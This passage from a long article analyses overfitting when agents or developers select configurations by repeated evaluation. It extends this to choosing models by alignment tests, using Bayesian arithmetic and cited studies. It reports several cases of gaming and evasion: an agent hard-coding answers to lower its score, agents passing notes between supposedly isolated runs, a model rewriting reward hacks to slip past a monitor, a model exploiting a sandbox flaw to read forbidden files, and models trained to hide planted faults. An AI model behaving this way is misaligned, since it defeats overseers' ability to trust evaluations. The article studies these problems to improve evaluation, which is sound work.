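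| Mismatch | The test data are harder than the validation data, or different in kind | Versions that no search selected, such as the starting one, show the same gap |
| Knowing manipulation | The agent understands the scoring and raises the score in ways that do not serve the goal | The code or logs contain answers or workarounds, or the gap closes when the agent loses access to what it used |

Blind selection can be a small problem even for agents, as it was in Bertran and colleagues' experiments with large validation sets.

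### Lucky scores and faulty ones

MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain would be luck, since the medals depend on the same test scores. The agents' results also got worse when they searched for longer, which looked like overfitting.

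In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on 30 of the competitions, running each one three times. They first let the agents split the data and report their own scores, as in the earlier work. They then gave both jobs to a separate program. It split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final version, and hid the labels of the last two parts from the agents. The table shows the agents' average percentile rank among the human competitors.

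| Who split the data and computed the scores | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

If the agents had overfitted to the 10% that guided the search, choosing the final version by those scores should have given worse results than choosing it by the unseen 10%. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from evaluation noise, such as lucky data splits and bugs, including one bug that produced perfect validation scores. They expect true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

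Noise and overfitting are harder to separate than this conclusion implies. If every candidate comes with its own data split and the search keeps the best score, it tends to keep the luckiest split, another case of the optimizer's curse. The experiment isolated one form of blind selection, fitting to reused examples, and showed little of it. But it can't separate the effects of lucky splits, scoring bugs and agents that knowingly inflated their reports, because the new procedure addressed all three at once.

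The agents in AIRA2 may have benefited more from losing control of the scoring than from the fixed split. Schneider and colleagues found that using a new split for every configuration reduced overtuning, but in their experiments a program always drew the splits and computed the scores. Choosing by test score would still have added about 4 percentile points in AIRA2, which could come from mismatch or from luck on the test set.

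In HarnessOpt-Bench, one agent, the optimiser, improves the harness of another. The optimiser sees every result and transcript on a set of development tasks, only the average score on the validation tasks, and nothing from the test tasks. It can't change the underlying model, the tasks or the scoring code. Ursekar and colleagues combined each of five models with three coding harnesses and ran every combination three times on each of four groups of tasks, for a total of 180 runs.

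Of the 162 runs with a validation score, 115 (71%) scored lower on the test tasks than in their best validation result. Ursekar and colleagues don't name a cause, because their data can't show whether the drop comes from overfitting through selection or from a mismatch between the validation and test tasks. They claim only that the best visible score is an optimistic estimate of test performance.

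Blind selection alone could produce this pattern, because the validation sets contained only 36 to 98 tasks. At a success rate of 50%, one pass through 66 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring of four equally good harnesses would score about 6 points above its true success rate on average. But all the runs on a benchmark shared the same validation and test tasks, so a slightly harder test set would have lowered dozens of results together.

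Scoring the starting harness on both sets would help distinguish between these explanations. One of the four starting harnesses scores zero on everything, so that benchmark would need a different starting harness. The restrictions make tampering with the scoring unlikely, but they don't stop an optimiser from writing what it learned about particular development tasks into the harness.

### New tasks and different benchmarks

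In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) measured the effect of new tasks directly, using 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Three methods first tuned the same agent on 12 of the tasks, with a budget of 200 attempts. Wang and colleagues then added the other 10 tasks, tested the tuned agents on them, and gave each method another 200 attempts to tune on all 22.

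GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt after analyzing earlier attempts, and Meta Harness edits the harness code. RELAI-VCL can edit both, and it rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, the company that developed RELAI-VCL.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after tuning on them | 10 new tasks, before tuning on them | All 22 tasks, after tuning on all |
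|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues mostly report scores for all 22 tasks together, and the figures for the new tasks are calculated from those. On the full set, the agent GEPA tuned on the first 12 tasks scored 54.5%, below the untuned agent's 56.8%. Each agent tried every task only twice, so the difference is a single success. On the new tasks alone, GEPA's agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and the untuned agent in 10, which is still weak evidence.

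GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and the additions were lessons for individual tasks, including details that appeared to come directly from those tasks. Meta Harness made general repairs, such as better handling of malformed tool calls, and its agent did well on the new tasks, but its second round of tuning made the agent worse.

The untuned agent attempted both sets, so its scores can be used to estimate mismatch. It scored 12.5 points lower on the new tasks, whereas GEPA's agent scored about 36 points lower, so mismatch probably explains only part of GEPA's drop. The scores cannot show whether GEPA's model predicted that its lessons would be useless elsewhere or that they would help.

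He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, studied much longer searches, running a loop like Karpathy's for 300 rounds on four problems. They measured gains both inside the loop and on separate benchmarks. By the end, gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those outside it. For comparison, they drew edits at random from a pool the model had written in the first round. Multiplying each average gain inside the loop by the average share that carried over gives the approximate gain outside it.

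| What the loop improved | Agent's gain in the loop | Agent's gain outside | Random edits' gain in the loop | Random edits' gain outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (drop in loss) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Solving maths problems (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| A prompt for answering questions (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

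The agent gained about twice as much as the random edits on the benchmark it was tuning on, but it was hardly ahead of them elsewhere. Most of its extra gain was therefore specific to that benchmark.

He and colleagues deliberately chose outside benchmarks that differed from those used in the loop. For example, the loop tuned on grade-school maths, and they tested the result on science questions and harder maths. This mismatch reduces the measured gain for both methods, so it can't easily explain why the agent lost a larger share of its gain than the random edits did. But they didn't test on fresh questions from the benchmark used in the loop, so the results don't distinguish fitting to particular questions from fitting to their general style. They also didn't examine whether the agent knew that its edits were narrow.

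He and colleagues link the gap to a narrowing in the agent's ideas. The text of the edits stayed varied, but over 500 rounds the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. When they forced the agent to vary its ideas, without showing it any outside score, the share of the gain that carried over rose from 44% to 71% on average. This suggests the narrowing caused part of the loss.

Narrowing the search can still produce good results. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents and finds no significant link between the variety of their solutions and their final performance. Agents that settled early on one direction tended to do better, and a simple search that always built on the best version so far nearly matched the best of the more elaborate ones. The two findings are compatible because a focused search can reach a good result even if its reported progress is exaggerated.

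### Answers written into the program

In the Quran experiment, the finished programs showed directly whether an agent had memorised answers. Askarbekuly and colleagues gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same task and instructions, with three runs each. The first study had no held-out set, and the scoring script printed the correct verse numbers whenever a program got a recording wrong.

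Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078 and refused to add special cases for single recordings. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, but its finished programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers. One of them recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned its answer directly. Both agents had found the same general algorithm, and Codex gained most of its lead after the thirteenth experiment.

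For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 of the 258 recordings and told both agents they had done so. They also removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs then contained no verse numbers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the study cannot show that telling the agents about the held-out set ended the memorisation. Removing the answers might have been enough, since it left the agents little to memorise.

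Codex still tuned very closely to the recordings it could see. In two of its three runs, the error fell to about 0.008 on those recordings but was about 0.08 on the held-out ones. This gap shows a lot of meta-overfitting, but there was little sign of overtuning. Codex's average held-out error in identifying and splitting verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, so its extra experiments seem to have been useless rather than harmful. But in the third run, it mistook one of only two held-out recordings without recitation for a recitation, which added 0.5 to its total error.

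Of the designs discussed here, this one gives the clearest evidence about manipulation. Verse numbers in this data set have six digits, so a short script can count them in a finished program without anyone guessing at the agent's intentions. The held-out recordings came from the same app as the others, which limits mismatch between the two sets. The gap that remained after the redesign is therefore probably due to blind selection, though three runs per agent is a small sample. It is less clear whether the memorised answers count as misconduct, because the instructions asked for a lower score and did not forbid memorising answers.

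The isolation was necessary because agents had found ways to pass information between runs. One Codex run used the shared version history to read earlier logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Claude runs twice saved notes for "future runs" without being asked. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs from the second study. If such leaks go unnoticed, searches that look independent may actually be one long search.

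### Harnesses and code changes that transferred

Many improvements found by agents do work elsewhere. Karpathy's 20 changes also made a larger, though still fairly small, language model train 11% faster. In the Quran app, the best agent-written program replaced software that people had developed over several months. Its error on the held-out recordings was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old software, although nobody had tuned the old software for this score.

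How well a tuned harness does on new tasks seems to depend on the kind of change made to it. In *Measure Then Revise*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a loop tune the harness of a customer-service agent on 50 tasks, then tested the result on 65 others. When the loop could only add written rules or checks before database changes, the chosen harness changed performance on the unseen tasks by −3.0 to +0.2 percentage points. Rules written to correct failures raised success on previously failed tasks by about 3 points but lowered it by 26 points on tasks the agent had already been solving.

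Results were much better when the loop instead wrote short programs that decide how much reasoning the model does at each turn. Of 180 such programs, 172 beat the starting harness on the unseen tasks, probably because more reasoning helps this model on most tasks. Using medium effort everywhere gave 48.2% accuracy, not significantly different from the 49.7% from the best version of the loop. However, 109 of the 180 programs went over budget by using more than twice as many output tokens as the starting harness.

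Sah and colleagues largely ruled out a mismatch between training and test tasks as the reason the rules failed. The benchmark's training tasks are easier in some ways than its test tasks. For example, customers in the training tasks always give an order number and never make conditional requests, which appear in 40% of the test tasks. Sah and colleagues therefore also drew both the training and test sets from the benchmark's test tasks, and the rules failed there too.

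They also measured how much improvement was lost by choosing the wrong candidate. In six runs of one version of the loop, the program within the budget that did best on the unseen tasks gained an average of 9.7 points on them, while the program selected on the search tasks gained only 5.4. The difference somewhat overstates the loss from selecting without the unseen tasks, because the best program's score on them was partly luck.

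A harness can also transfer to models not used to tune it. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned a harness for one model on Terminal-Bench and used it with six others without further tuning. All six scored higher on a set of 18 held-out tasks, by an average of about 10 points, or roughly two tasks. On six other test suites, the same harness raised three scores by 3 to 6 points and left the rest almost unchanged.

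In HarnessOpt-Bench, however, Ursekar and colleagues tried the finished harnesses with two new models per benchmark, and on three of the four benchmarks every harness kept only part of its gain. The model is part of the evaluation environment, so at least some of the gain was probably specific to the original model. On the fourth benchmark, the starting harness didn't work at all, so any working harness counted as an improvement with every model.

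### Why a fixed seed is not enough

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose changes to a program and a scoring function evaluates them. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that the system may find inputs that exploit the scoring function to get a high score, and recommends using fixed random seeds and checking the winning programs on held-out data after the search.

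A fixed seed makes scores repeatable. Every candidate program faces the same random events, so none can win by getting an easier run or by rerunning until it gets lucky. But those events also become a permanent part of the evaluation environment, so a program can win just because it suits them. Rerunning it under the same seed will return the same score, which may look like confirmation.

The configurations that Eimer and colleagues tuned on a single Acrobot seed overfit to that seed. An AI agent that can see the test inputs could go further and write the answers into its program.

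Other checks in the guidance address some of these problems. Running the program twice on the same input catches outputs that depend on chance, but a program with memorised answers passes because it gives the same answer both times. A suspiciously short running time can reveal memorised answers, and keeping the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see makes deliberate exploits harder to find. None of these checks detects a program that scored well by luck under the chosen seed.

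The held-out check can detect both luck and memorised answers, because neither helps on new data. It is less useful against a bug in the scoring code, which may inflate the held-out score too. If the held-out data come from the same simulated building as the rest of the data, a warehouse robot that gives up after 45 seconds will pass even if that time limit suits only that building.

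## Choosing between models by alignment tests

A language model developer runs an outer loop when it trains several candidates, gives each the same alignment tests and keeps one that passes. A model is *aligned* if it acts as its developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Here the configuration is the training recipe (data, rewards, learning rate and so on), and the evaluation environment is the set of tests. A misaligned model that passes because of a peculiarity of those tests has an environment-specific gain.

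### Selecting with a detector or training against it

A developer can penalise a model during training for failing a misalignment test, or keep the test out of training and discard the finished model if it fails. Both methods favour models that pass, but they can give very different results.

Suppose that 10% of a developer's recipes produce an aligned model, and that the test is right 90% of the time for aligned and misaligned models alike. Of 1,000 finished models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes is therefore aligned with probability 50%. In general, by Bayes' rule,

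P(aligned | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

where p is the share of candidates that are aligned, a is the pass rate of aligned models and b is the pass rate of misaligned ones. Selection raises the probability from 10% to 50% without changing any model, because most of the models it discards are misaligned.

A penalty during training does change the models. Suppose that every misaligned model that fails the test has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes. A small adjustment during training can then avoid the penalty while leaving the model misaligned. If almost all candidates end up passing, the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones, and a passing model has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% figure also depends on a guess about which adjustment training will find.

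Repeated feedback from a detector can make it easier to evade, as an experiment in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic took training transcripts that its reward-hacking monitor reliably flagged and asked the model to rewrite them to make the hacks harder to detect. With one attempt, detection rates fell, but every hack still exceeded the threshold for a severe issue. With up to ten rounds of five variants each, and with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. The experiment changed transcripts, not model weights, and Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it does not train against this monitor.

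### Retrying until a candidate passes

In the example, 18% of candidates pass, so the developer needs to test between five and six on average to find one that passes. The first pass comes on attempt t with probability 0.82^(t−1) × 0.18, and the probability that it comes on attempt t and the model is aligned is 0.82^(t−1) × 0.09. Dividing the second by the first gives a 50% chance that the passing model is aligned, whatever the value of t. A model that passes after ten failures is therefore as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first attempt, provided that the candidates are independent and the failures don't influence later recipes.

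Selection achieves much less when aligned candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent. Suppose each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones. A candidate that passes seven such tests has a 56% chance of being aligned, even if only 1% of candidates are. But the developer would have to train about 118 candidates, on average, to get one that passes all seven.

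### Revising the recipe after a failure

Developers usually look at why a model failed, revise the recipe and train again, so their search is adaptive rather than a choice from a fixed list. A revision may remove the cause of the failure, or it may only stop the next model from showing the problem on this test.

Suppose revisions of the second kind leave the share of aligned candidates at 10% but raise the pass rate of misaligned ones from 10% to 45%. A passing model is then aligned with probability

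0.09 / (0.09 + 0.405), or about 18%.

To the developer, the revisions seem to have worked, because the overall pass rate has risen from 18% to about 50%. The pass rate would have risen by the same amount if the revisions had made 49% of candidates aligned and left the test as accurate as before, and a passing model would then be aligned with probability 90%. The developer cannot distinguish these cases from the pass rate alone, but could do so with a second test that played no part in the revisions, if it is as accurate as the first test originally was and its errors are independent of the first test's. The second test would pass about 18% of all candidates if the revisions had only made the first test less accurate, and about 50% if they had made 49% of candidates aligned.

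AI agents can now do this kind of revision too. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search for ways to correct alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposed methods relied on the same published technique. The agents then improved their methods over many iterations, so their scores need the same check on a separate test.

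### When training on a test can pay off

It doesn't follow that a developer should keep every alignment test out of training. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes

odds of alignment after a pass = (a / b) × odds of alignment before the test.

Training on a test usually lowers a/b, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also raise the share of candidates that are aligned. In the example with revised recipes, a/b falls from 9 to 2. A model that passes would still be as likely to be aligned as before if the revisions also raised the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 33%. If training on the test made every candidate pass, that share would have to reach 50%.

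Whether such a rise is plausible may depend on timing. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake a test, so training on the test could shape its values before they settle, whereas a capable model late in training could learn to give the expected answers without changing its goals. Training on the test early might be worthwhile even if it makes the test useless later. Ordinary training already rewards many things related to alignment, such as honest answers, so leaving the test out of training would not preserve a model untouched by alignment-related training.

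If the pass rate is 18%, a developer that can afford only one full training run has an 82% chance of ending up with a model that fails. If the developer would release that model anyway, improving the training recipe is more useful than keeping the test informative.

Selecting models with some alignment tests makes the chosen model less likely to be aligned. Suppose a test favors models that admit few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with small faults may admit them, while a misaligned one denies everything. If 10% of the candidate models are aligned, and 60% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones pass, a model that passes has about a 7% chance of being aligned.

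A developer with a good detector and enough money may do best to use some training runs to find out which recipes are bad, and then drop those recipes altogether instead of editing them until their models pass.

### What the candidates have in common

The calculations for retries assume that each candidate is an independent draw. Real candidates usually come from the same team, use much of the same data and differ in only a few settings. They may therefore succeed or fail together, and a test may be wrong about all of them in the same way.

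The table compares three extreme cases. In each, every candidate has a 10% chance of being aligned, aligned models pass 90% of the time, and misaligned ones pass 10% of the time on average. When candidates share their alignment, either all are aligned or none are. When they share a blind spot in the test, there is a 10% chance that every misaligned candidate passes, and otherwise they all fail.

| What the candidates share | Aligned, if the first candidate passes | Aligned, if the first fails and the second passes | Aligned, if the first three all pass | Aligned, if the developer retries until one passes |
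|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Their alignment | 50% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| A blind spot in the test | 50% | 99% | 10% | 91% |

If the candidate models are either all aligned or all misaligned, a failed test suggests that the whole approach doesn't work. Trying more candidates until one passes then mostly means waiting for the test to pass a misaligned model by mistake, and selecting the one that passes doesn't improve alignment on average. Three passes in a row are strong evidence that the approach works.

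This reverses if the test may have a blind spot that applies to all the misaligned candidates. A failure shows that the test can catch misaligned models of this kind, so a later pass is reassuring. Because so few candidates are aligned, three passes in a row probably mean that the test is missing the misaligned ones. Retrying does better on average than it would with independent errors, since misaligned candidates don't each get a new chance to pass by luck. But if the blind spot exists, selecting models with the test is worthless, and the developer may not know.

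A real developer doesn't know the 10% figure either, so a run of passes could mean that the recipe works or that the test is faulty. Testing more candidates in the same way cannot show which explanation is right.

Shared blind spots do occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that in one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the partner's sandbox, an isolated test computer, to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then found that the earlier model Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity but acknowledges that its own evaluations missed this and other recent cases that outside evaluators caught.

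Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for the newer Mythos 5.2. A judge with access to readings of the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. If the awareness makes models behave better, every candidate that recognises the tests will look safer than it is.

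### A simulation over many generations

Alignment tests can also select models over several generations, if developers build new models on the ones that scored well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this with populations of abstract models. Each model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one value for how much it improves the test score and another for how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

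In the simplest version, the two numbers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π),

which is 25% at ρ = 0 and about 10% at ρ = 0.8. After selection with ρ = 0, the average share was 35%, and with ρ = 1 it was zero. True value rose from about zero to 0.40 as the correlation increased, yet the final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 throughout. An observer who saw only the scores could not have told a good test from a useless one.

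Another version has three clusters of beliefs: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters have the same average effect on the score, so the test barely distinguishes them. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. The final figure counts every harmful belief that raises the score, including some from the neutral cluster, so it does not mean that the share tripled.

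Eicher then compared several changes against a fixed test. When the only change was to replace test questions as deceptive beliefs spread, true value fell. Making the test gradually more accurate reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Only combining both changes with random mutation of beliefs reduced deception and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so the combination may include an unnecessary change.

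The simulation contains no real models, and its main result follows largely from how closely the score is assumed to track true value. The simulation shows how a fixed test could let harmful traits spread, but does not estimate how often this happens.

### Calibrating tests on models with planted faults

All of these calculations depend on the pass rate of misaligned models, which a developer can't measure on candidates whose alignment is unknown. One solution is to train models with known faults and count how many pass the test.

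Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*, all from one open language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted the behaviours by training on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

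An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

The success rates behind these averages varied widely with the behavior and the training method. With chat as its only tool, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger training against confession.

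The auditing tools may themselves be overfitted. Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker training against confession. Among models trained on documents, tools that read or alter a model's internal states raised auditing success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models with the weaker training, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models with the stronger training. Overfitting to those 12 models would produce this pattern, but so would the other models being harder to audit.

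Suppose again that 10% of candidates are aligned and that 90% of those pass. If an audit catches 35.5% of misaligned models, a passing model has about a 13% chance of being aligned. That chance rises to 19% if the audit catches 58% of them, and falls to 11% if it catches 22.2%. These figures are only illustrative, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often an audit would wrongly fail a sound model, and because naming a hidden behaviour is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

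A fuller calibration would include models with no planted fault and models with each fault planted at several strengths, such as flattering users in 5%, 20% or 50% of conversations. The results would show the smallest fault that a test can reliably detect. Without that information, a 97% pass rate on a safety benchmark is hard to interpret.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them leaves recognisable traces inside a model. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage Anthropic. A model that hides its sabotage would be harder to catch.

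### What Anthropic discloses about selection

Anthropic's April report describes a division like the one between training, validation and test data. The outer layer of training-time monitoring, audits and post-release monitoring serves as the test set. Anthropic says it doesn't train against this layer or use it repeatedly while developing a fix. When the outer layer reveals a problem, staff build a small, separate evaluation that recreates it and test fixes on that evaluation. The training data for the fix come from a third source.

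This protects against the most direct kinds of overfitting, but the audits still influence training. Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes acts on their findings, and that frequent revision in response to evaluations could have much the same effect as training on them. It judges the risk to be low for Mythos Preview, partly because staff designed the latest training tasks to differ from the evaluations and did not check them against any evaluation during development. A technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, so monitoring that reasoning was not a fully held-out test.

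The September system card reports that Anthropic tested snapshots of the model throughout the later stages of training. Except where marked, the card's evaluations do not share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training. Its description of these tests does not say whether audit scores help decide which snapshot to release or which of several training recipes to use.

Anthropic noticed during training that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. A review found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged such hacking or left openings for it, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future runs. Removing them addresses a cause of the behaviour. Anthropic also added training tasks that discourage hacking, which could either correct the tendency or teach the model to avoid hacking only in similar tasks.

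Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found that the training summary in the November card for Mythos 5.2 was not meaningfully different from earlier ones, so it probably doesn't include more about how Anthropic chooses between recipes. If Anthropic chooses snapshots by audit score, luck should inflate the winner's score only slightly, because the September audit averaged about 4,100 investigations per model. But those investigations drew on one list of about 2,100 scenarios, with limited coverage of very long tasks, several AI agents working together, and languages other than English. The audit could miss a fault in every snapshot if the fault appears only in such conditions.

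## What reduces the overfitting, and what each remedy leaves

A configuration can win because of run-to-run noise, because it fits one environment well, or because the score measures the wrong thing. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, repeating every test in the same warehouse averages out the noise but doesn't remove the advantage that the 45-second limit has there.

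| Source of the misleading score | Remedies | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | Repeated scoring, new data splits, more cautious selection | Gains that recur on every run in the same environment |
| Environment-specific gain | More environments, or harder ones | Quirks that all the chosen environments share |
| Mismatch between score and goal | A different measure for the final check, inspection of the winner | Faults that the second measure and the inspectors also miss |

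### Scoring each configuration more than once

The simplest remedy for noise is to score each configuration on several splits of the data and average the results. In five-fold cross-validation, designers cut the data into five parts, train on four and score on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored on every part once. The table gives the effects, compared with a single 80/20 split, that Schneider and colleagues estimated from their 14,400 tuning runs.

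| Scoring method | Models trained per configuration | Odds of overtuning | Size of overtuning, when it occurs | Test regret (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random 80/20 splits | 5 | −23% | −27% | −0.005 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | −25% | −27% | −0.006 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | −38% | −39% | −0.007 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first five models. Going from five to 25 makes the search take five times as much computation and lowers test regret by only another 0.001 or 0.002. Designers could save some of that computation by dropping weak configurations after a few splits, which Schneider and colleagues suggested but did not test.

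In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) studied drawing a new random split for every configuration, which takes almost no extra effort. This seems unwise because configurations that share a split also share much of their chance error, and the shared part cannot affect which one wins. With 20% of the data used for validation, reshuffling reduces the correlation between two configurations' errors to about a fifth of its former value, so the winner's score overstates its merit by more.

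Reshuffling can still lead to a better choice. Similar configurations tend to make similar errors, so one unlucky split can make all the good configurations look bad. If each gets its own split, at least some will probably get a fair score. In simulations, Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffling helped when many configurations were nearly as good as the best and the errors were not too strongly correlated. It hurt when a shared split would have shifted all the scores by about the same amount. In theory, it makes almost no difference to cross-validation on large data sets, because cross-validation uses every observation once for validation anyway.

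On real tuning problems, a reshuffled single split often did about as well as five-fold cross-validation, with less computation. As mentioned earlier, reshuffling reduced overtuning for single splits with ROC AUC as the metric, lowering both its odds and its size by about a quarter. But across all metrics and scoring methods, reshuffling raised both by about 5%.

### Stopping early, or not taking the top score

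Stopping a search sooner gives it fewer chances to replace a good configuration with one that scored better by luck. In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed a stopping rule that compares the possible gain from further search with the noise in the cross-validation score. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, the rule made overtuning about 24% smaller where it occurred. They call this a small effect and suggest there was little room for improvement because these runs already used cross-validation and a search method that overtunes less. Stopping early can miss better configurations.

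Some searches don't need early stopping. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared several search methods over 200 trials and found that validation and test regret fell together, with no method overfitting enough to require stopping early. The study still kept validation and test data separate as a precaution.

Another option is to change how the winner is chosen after the search. Many tuning programs fit a statistical model that predicts any configuration's score from the scores so far. Designers can pick the configuration with the best predicted score (the *posterior mean*) instead of the best observed score. Suppose one learning rate scores 88 while its neighbours score 79 and 80, and another scores 85 between two neighbours at 84. Averaging each with its neighbours, as a crude prediction, gives 82.3 for the first and 84.3 for the second,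 so the second is the better pick. This assumes that performance changes smoothly between neighbouring settings. According to Schneider and colleagues, Lévesque found in a 2018 study of 118 data sets that choosing by posterior mean could improve results further when combined with reshuffling.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes tuning as normally aiming for strong average performance on a given validation set. A more cautious method, the *lower confidence bound*, subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each score, so a configuration with a noisy score needs a larger lead to win. In an earlier example, a hundred configurations had merit 80 and noise of 1 point, and another hundred had merit 78 and noise of 4 points. Taking the top score selected one of the worse configurations almost every time. Subtracting two standard errors reduces this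 to about 35% of the time, and subtracting three reduces it to about 4%.

With this method, a good configuration with only a few runs may lose to a mediocre one with many. The method also needs a reliable standard error, which a few runs may not provide. With DQN's default settings on Cartpole, for example, three runs sometimes all end near 250 by luck. Because their scores are so close, the estimated standard error is small, and the lower bound barely corrects the score.

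In 1997 Andrew Ng argued in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* that it can be better to choose a candidate whose validation error is not the lowest. Among the two hundred configurations above, for example, one that scores 88 almost certainly has a merit of 78, because the better kind's scores vary too little to reach 88. One that scores 81 has about a 76% chance of being the better kind.

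Ng's method, LOOCVCV, estimates the true performance of the top-scoring of n candidates for different values of n. If this estimate peaks at n = 20, the method picks a candidate about 5% from the top of the ranking. In Ng's experiments, which covered one domain, this consistently beat taking the top candidate, even with fairly large validation sets. Schneider and colleagues report that the method can pick a candidate too far down the ranking when there is little noise. It requires candidates drawn independently, as in random search, and a metric that averages over single items, which rules out ROC AUC.

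Lévesque also tried reserving extra data just for choosing among the finalists and found that it made the final models worse, probably because the search had less data, which made every earlier comparison noisier. The AutoML program ML-Plan avoids part of this loss by searching on a portion of the training data and then rescoring the best candidates on all of it. An ordinary held-out test set differs from data reserved for selection because it plays no part in the choice.

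### Spreading the runs over more environments

*GeNeX* (2026) distinguishes overfitting caused by repeated selection from overfitting caused by a validation set that doesn't represent the data the model will later be used on. The methods above address only repeated selection.

Testing on new seeds reveals gains that depend on the tuning seeds, but doesn't remove those gains. Tuning on more seeds can remove them, though it may also weaken the search. Eimer and colleagues found that on Acrobot, increasing the number of tuning seeds from one to ten improved random search's average result on test seeds from 137 to 100 (lower is better), but worsened that of another search method, DEHB, from 341 to 465.

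To expose the 45-second limit, the designers need more buildings. In the earlier example, robust configurations average 70 parcels with a standard deviation of 3 between buildings, and specialised ones average 60 with a standard deviation of 15. If the designers average each configuration's score over ten independent buildings, both spreads shrink by a factor of √10, to about 0.95 and 4.74. With c_k again for the average of the largest of k standard normal draws, the best specialised configuration leads on average only if

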